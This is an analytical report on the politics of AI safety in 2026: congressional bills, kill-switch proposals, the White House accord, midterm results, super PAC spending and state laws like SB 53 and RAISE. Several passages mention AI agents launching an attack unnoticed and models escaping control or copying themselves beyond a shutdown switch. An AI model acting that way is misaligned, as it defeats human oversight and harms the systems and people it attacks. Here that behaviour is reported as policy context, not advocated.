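Other critics suspected marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to make the product sound powerful. Coxon had a good reply, which was that he gained nothing from a higher share price. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their stock, and he left after four. Forlini writes that Coxon gave up his shares, though strictly he gave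 up the chance to get them two months later.

Hubinger can't use that defense, since he still worked at Anthropic. Axios defends him by saying that Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have given similar odds for years. But a company can repeat a marketing claim for years, so this only shows that he didn't make up the odds for the occasion. What he said is a better defense, because investors who like a powerful product are unlikely to be impressed that the company doesn't know how to control the next one.

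Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, thinks extinction is unlikely but that the fear of it may help a movement against the AI industry. If Lichtenberg is right about data centers, the help has mostly gone the other way so far, because the movement already existed and its anger gave Coxon an audience. The fear could still help the movement later. But people who fear extinction would want safer models, while towns would want to stop data centers that raise their electricity bills, and either group could get what it wants without helping the other.

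### What members of Congress asked for

By September 11 dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Some wanted Congress to talk about AI, and others already had bills.

| Request | Who made it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Special session of Congress on AI | Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | September 9 |
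| Select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego, Democrat | By September 11 |
| Rules for tracking and controlling AI agents | Josh Gottheimer, Democrat, and Mike Lawler, Republican | September 9 |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | September 3 |
| Kill switch for advanced AI | Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican | July 23 |
| Licensed outside assessors, with a power to suspend development | Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat | July |
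| Federal testing program | Josh Hawley, Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | September 2025 |

Four of the five bills in the table were public before Coxon resigned. Gottheimer and Lawler announced the fifth the day after, but cited the Hugging Face attack as their reason. Coxon's warning seems to have given legislators a chance to promote bills they already had, much as the attack had done for Lieu and Moran. Solender reports that Hawley and Blumenthal used the warning to press congressional leaders for a vote. Casar asked for hearings on the ban, and Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI at the end of the month.

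The requests that seem to be new, for a special session and a select committee, would not have committed anyone to a policy. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the election, and its leaders showed no interest in Luna's session. The select committee had better prospects. Lieu had privately suggested one to Democratic leaders, and most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support, though some members worried that it would take work from their own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had not decided.

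The top Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility with them. The member still liked the idea of a select committee, because having staff learn a lot about AI would be "a waste" when the committee could "do that work for me". The member rejected an elite cue from a stranger but wanted one from colleagues.

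In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg lists both proposals among the immediate political responses to Coxon but doesn't name either politician. If the MP was Alex Sobel, his proposal can hardly have been a response, because he introduced ControlAI's bill on the day Coxon resigned. A treaty would address Coxon's complaint more directly than any of the American bills, since he blamed a race that one country can't end by itself, but it would also take the longest.

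### Two kinds of kill switch

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that develop advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend a system or shut it down, which could include cutting off users' access. The Department of Homeland Security could order a suspension or shutdown. Moran also wrote that week that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill for a switch that the companies, not the government, would control. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he thought this was the only idea Congress could manage soon. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably after them too. He planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly objected.

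Kennedy's version avoids giving officials a power they could abuse, for instance against a company that had annoyed the president. But a company loses customers every minute its model is off, so it has a reason to delay shutting it down, and its competitors have no reason to pause too. The department wouldn't lose money by acting, though it would know less than the company about what the model was doing.

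Neither switch helps unless somebody notices the problem in time. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack because AI agents had launched it without people noticing or stepping in. Neither switch could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere, either. A kill switch is therefore better suited to a repeat of the July attack than to the catastrophe Coxon described, though that is still a decent reason to have one.

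### "Maybe a year"

The day after Coxon's thread, Sanders announced a briefing for senators of both parties on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The closed-door briefing took place at the Capitol on September 16. The speakers on the program were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

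When asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and that many now expected it in only a few. Afterwards he told reporters that AI was already designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

Hinton's deadline is shorter than those forecasts because Congress would have to act before superintelligence arrived, and agencies need time to hire people and write rules. But the deadline is a guess based on other people's guesses, and a week earlier he had told the BBC that nobody knew how to estimate the danger. His warning also came at a bad time for legislation. The House was about to leave for the election, and a new Congress taking office on January 3 would have a little over eight months of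 his one-year deadline left.

Lieu said afterwards that people must control AI and not the other way around, and Sanders noticed a growing sense of urgency among members, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Both men already had bills on the subject, so their reactions are little evidence of the briefing's effect. Republicans' reactions would be more useful, but Kennedy was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Hinton's briefing can't have prompted Kennedy's kill switch plan either, since Semafor had reported it before dawn that morning.

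### The Thune-Klobuchar talks

That autumn, the bill with the best chance of passing was the one Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

Thune and Klobuchar had been working on their AI bill for weeks at least before Coxon resigned. They had got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on July 30 Klobuchar said they would advance the new one "immediately" after the August recess. Coxon's resignation may have hurried them, but the dates don't support the claim in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) that it largely motivated the bill.

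*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. Within a day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disagreements over how far the bill should go.

Aides described the draft to Reuters. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the duty of care would require developers of the most capable models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for evidence that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe model, though a company could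 challenge the decision in federal court. Much would depend on what counted as "reasonable", which Reuters could not find out.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the danger Coxon feared. Cruz said on X that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which mostly means people using AI to build weapons. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". A law could effectively stop a terrorist from using a chatbot and still not cover an AI system that causes harm without being told to.

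The Senate's two leading Republicans publicly disagreed about a bill's chances. Thune said on September 14 that Congress could put up guardrails without hurting America's lead, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report. The next day his deputy, John Barrasso, said he did not expect a bill to reach a vote. At a policy lunch that day, Republican senators barely talked about regulating AI, several of them told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), although reporters were still paying it a lot of attention a week after the thread.

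By September 16, Everett and Gold considered the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". On September 29, the talks were stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could now consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that", he told Everett and Gold.

### What stood in the way

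The simplest obstacle was time, since the House had one week in session left before the election and the Senate three. But lack of time can't explain why senators who had started work by July still had nothing to introduce at the end of September, especially since they could have released a text without a vote.

Preemption was harder to resolve. Part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. This was much narrower than the ten-year ban the Senate had rejected in 2025. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, still opposed it if the federal rules were too weak, and she wanted independent testing. A state gives up little when strict federal rules replace its own, but weak ones could leave people with less protection than before. So the negotiators couldn't settle preemption until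 they had agreed on how strict the bill would be.

Obernolte and Trahan had the same trouble in the House. Their bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, and that provision lost them the support of some Democrats and some of the safety advocates who might otherwise have backed the bill.

The senators were close to a deal when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to tell the public about the risks of their systems. It objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, orders that would stop a company from doing something. The objection could be seen as self-interested, but Anthropic also had some reason to worry about how officials would use this power, because the administration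 had forced it to suspend its best models in June.

President Trump was probably the largest obstacle. Reuters took his claim that existing powers were enough as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. His opposition also made a compromise less attractive. A Democrat who accepted preemption to get a safety law would anger allies in the states and, if Trump vetoed the bill, would still have no safety law. Many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI in 2027, when they hoped to have a majority and be able to ask for more.

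### The accord

Speaker Mike Johnson had described an alternative on September 15, saying that the companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to. He and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House.

The meeting took place on September 29, the day Semafor reported the standstill in the Senate. Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

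The companies promised four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed. The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause to the summer's break-ins.

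| | Senate draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Auditors sent by the commerce secretary | An auditor or evaluator working with the company |
| Who could block a release | The government, subject to the courts | Only the company |
| State laws | No enforcement on certain risks | No change |
| Legal force | Binding, if Congress had passed it and Trump had signed | None |

The accord replaced no existing law, but in practice it took the place of the bill the Senate couldn't agree on, at least until after the election. It is also less demanding than Biden's 2023 order, which made leading developers share their safety test results with the government until Trump revoked it. Under the accord, the results go to each company's own board.

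The accord's defenders can say that it exists, while the Senate bill did not. Outside audits and board committees are improvements if the companies carry them out. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant step, and the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies that have already paid for an audit system may have less reason to fight a law requiring one.

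But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits even if one faced a much easier test.

The accord does even less about the race, which was Coxon's main complaint. A company that finds a problem and delays its model for three months still falls three months behind the other five. It might accept the delay if it knew the others would do the same, but neither it nor the government can see their audits.

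## Elections, campaign money and the laws that passed

Five weeks after the companies signed the accord, Americans voted in the midterm elections. By then two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Democrats, the more worried party in most polls, won both chambers of Congress. It is unclear whether worry about AI changed how people voted, because Democrats won in many places where they usually lose, and voters were angry about many other things.

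### What 56 percent of voters said

In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Reports of the 56 percent total differ on what the question was about. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the "crucial or major factor" as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers" from its own exit poll. American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so these may all describe the same question.

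A poll question that asks about AI and data centers together can't show which one mattered to voters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 voters are asked whether either issue mattered to them. In one case, 460 cared only about data centers, 40 only about AI and 60 about both. In another, 260 cared only about data centers, 200 only about AI and 100 about both. Either way, 56 percent would say yes, though AI mattered to 100 voters in the first case and 300 in the second. Even those 300 might have been thinking about their jobs rather than losing control of AI.

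People's reasons for opposing data centers suggest that the first case is closer to the truth. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

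A voter can also name as many "major factors" as she likes, so an issue can qualify without being a top priority. That summer, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed having a data center nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

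Opposition to data centers probably changed some votes. In the August survey, opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This is fairly good evidence, although some people may have chosen their candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

Republicans who changed sides late still lost elections. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had paused permits for new data centers, had said only a year earlier that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown after Democrats attacked him for supporting tax breaks for data centers. Both men might have lost anyway in such a year.

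### Forty-one local votes

Voters also decided on data centers directly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. Voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other counts range from 33 to 43, partly because some trackers published before the last results were in.

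Many of the measures were milder than headlines about bans suggested. The most common type in the Midwest capped a data center's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others lasted only 180 days. One of the stricter measures, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

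These votes passed laws or instructed local officials, which is more than most of the politicians discussed here have achieved. They are a poor measure of national opinion because towns tend to hold them where a project has already upset people. They also do little about dangerous models, since a company that can't build in one Ohio town may build in another state and train the same model there.

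### William Lawrence's pause

William Lawrence, who won a House seat around Lansing, Michigan, linked data centers to extinction. Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic primary in August with nearly 44 percent of the vote while two moderates split the rest. At the time, he was calling for a 12-month federal moratorium on new data centers, according to Common Dreams' *‘Organized People Can Beat Organized Money’* (2026).

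On September 17, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Lawrence released a broader plan that would pause the development of advanced AI as well as data centers, set safety requirements for new models, and tax AI profits to pay for public jobs. Michigan Public's *Will Lawrence rolls out plan for regulating Big Tech, data centers* (2026) reported that he accused the companies of building a "mass unemployment machine" that nobody wanted and that AI experts feared "could wipe out all of humanity". Voters could agree with the claim about jobs or the one about extinction without accepting both.

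The strategist for his Republican opponent, Tom Barrett, said the two men had the same concerns about AI and that Barrett was looking at international treaties on advanced AI. They disagreed mainly about data centers, which Barrett wanted to leave to local governments.

The race was also very close. Lawrence first took the lead around 2 a.m., according to Michigan Public's *Barrett concedes to Lawrence as Democrats net another battleground victory* (2026). A narrow win in a strong year for Democrats suggests that his support for a pause on advanced AI did not lose him the election, but it doesn't show that the pause helped. The next day he listed his priorities as a local office, town hall meetings, a smaller defense budget and regulation of data centers. He didn't mention the pause, so his first bills will be a better guide to how much it matters to him.

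Michigan also elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate. He has proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff won easily and used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product risks human extinction.

### Two networks of super PACs

Two rival networks tried to influence who would write AI laws. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stricter safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports how much they raised, and NDTV Profit reports their spending and results.

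| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

An independent tracker found only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks' own totals are probably higher because they include state races and other activities.

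Leading the Future's better success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. In the largest such effort, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

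The advertisements are even weaker evidence of what voters think about AI, because they often didn't mention it. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups did much the same in Texas. A network that thought its position on AI was popular would presumably have mentioned it.

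Campaign money could still help win a race. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026).

Donors found it harder to buy a candidate's position on AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million helping Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat, now says AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

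### Alex Bores in Manhattan

The most expensive test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on June 23, 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had worked for the software company Palantir and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In November 2025, before the governor had signed the law, Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat him.

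It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. An early ad said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, beat Bores 39 percent to 35 percent.

Bores may have lost because of Leading the Future's attack, since he would have tied if about two voters in a hundred had switched from Lasher to him. But Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, and Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Much of the campaign was about Israel. The attack also made Bores far better known than a two-term legislator in a crowded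 field would normally be, so he might have finished lower without it.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Bores, a supporter of AI safety, out of Congress, but Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher's supporter Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. Voters therefore did not reject AI regulation by choosing Lasher over Bores.

The network may have wanted to frighten other politicians more than it wanted to win a seat. Before the primary, Molly White, the researcher who runs the independent tracker, predicted that the winning side would use its victory as a threat. A legislator in another state could look at Bores and decide that an AI bill wasn't worth the trouble.

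That doesn't seem to have happened on any large scale. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry. After the primary, Brockman faced protests from OpenAI employees and dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than super PACs on this issue.

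Public First has not proved the power of its money either. It outspent its rival in Manhattan by nearly two to one and lost. Some observers also see the contest as a fight between companies over who gets to influence future laws, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026). Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but it also competes with OpenAI for customers and investors. A voter who saw an ad about "MAGA" had no way to know that either company was involved.

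### The polls on SB 1047

The law that made Bores a target grew out of a failed California bill. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

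Both sides commissioned polls that August. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found 70 percent of Californians in favor and 13 percent against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against.

The two groups had described the bill very differently, the institute without mentioning any costs and the chamber without mentioning any benefits. The institute told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. The chamber told people about a new state agency, orders from bureaucrats, and small startups that might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. It added that companies might leave California and take jobs with them.

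The chamber's question was more misleading than the institute's. A small startup can't usually spend $100 million training a model, and amendments that month had already removed the proposed agency, though a smaller board remained. The institute's description was accurate but left out the cost of the precautions, and few people oppose appropriate precautions if they aren't told the cost.

Hardly anyone outside politics and the industry had read the bill, so most respondents were probably reacting to the description they had just heard. Their answers reflected little existing opinion about the bill itself. They might have firmly believed both that companies should pay for disasters and that California drives businesses away, but each poll brought up only one of these views.

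Governor Gavin Newsom could therefore have cited a poll to support either signing or vetoing the bill. He vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it would give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when a smaller one used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a law about AI in hospitals or power grids, but it's weaker against a bill about loss of control, because the most capable models are the most likely to escape human control.

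OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them, which limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

### What survived the veto

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended making AI companies more transparent. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on that idea. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. In December, Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

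| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and public | Required, and public |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
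| Largest fines | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of about $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power. Bores and his co-sponsor originally wanted the same amount, with $30 million for later violations, but they cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to those in the law California passed. A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centers. The reports and published plans probably matter more, since journalists, courts and employees can cite a company's own plan when the company breaks it.

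Both laws deal directly with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The possible causes it lists include a model escaping its developer's control. Neither law stops a company from building or releasing a dangerous model. The New York legislature had passed a version that banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

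AI companies became more supportive as California's bills became less strict. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but after legislators had removed the audit requirement. OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of California's, and spoke well of the law after he signed it. Critics could say that the industry supports only rules that place little burden on it. Supporters could answer that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, is in force.

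Public support seems to have done little to protect the stricter provisions. In a June 2025 poll, 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act, but its sponsors still had to weaken it. The companies' lobbyists know exactly which clause a governor wants to remove, while voters who support the bill rarely do.

In 2026 California took up AI audits, which SB 53 lacked. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, was designed to let the state approve private organizations to check AI models against safety standards. As McNerney first wrote it, developers who passed would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That would have encouraged companies to volunteer for audits, but also to look for the most lenient auditor. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed the risk of lenient auditing with a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. The two bills complement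 each other because a register makes audits more trustworthy only if somebody orders or requests them.

Illinois has a measure on frontier models, SB 315. National Law Review (2026) expects the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the standard for companies, since Congress is unlikely to override them soon. Not all of these laws concern catastrophe. Colorado's, for example, covers automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans.

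Some of the people who wrote the state laws have been elected to Congress. Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's law, won a U.S. House seat there. Public First supported both.

### The agenda of the next Congress

Congress still hasn't passed a comparable law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to leave state AI laws alone, and its talks on a federal law stalled in September 2026. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It already has more than two dozen members. A caucus can't pass laws, so joining one is roughly equivalent to signing a statement, but this one plans to draft bills and to help Congress find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions.

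The most developed House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Internal use matters because a model can escape or do damage before a company sells it.

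Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. This should win back some of the Democrats who disliked the original. But Obernolte hasn't agreed to it, and without him the bill would lose much of its appeal to Republicans.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is likely to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her framework would make NIST standards enforceable and require independent audits before a model's release. Developers would also have to report incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The framework is much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, though it is still an outline rather than a bill.

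With 56 Senate seats, Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded his opponents after the election that nothing passes without 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold helps explain why his side could lose so many arguments with voters and still expect to do well in Congress.

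Many Republicans have already joined Democrats on electricity. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the costs of powering data centers. The vote was only procedural, but 73 votes are more than the Senate needs to override a veto. No bill on loss of control of AI has come close to 73 votes.

Owen Daniels, a policy analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House sent to Congress in March. The framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Trump might sign a bill limited to those subjects, but it would leave out the danger that Lawrence and El-Sayed promised to address. They could instead try to attach safety rules to a spending or defense bill that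 Trump would find hard to veto.
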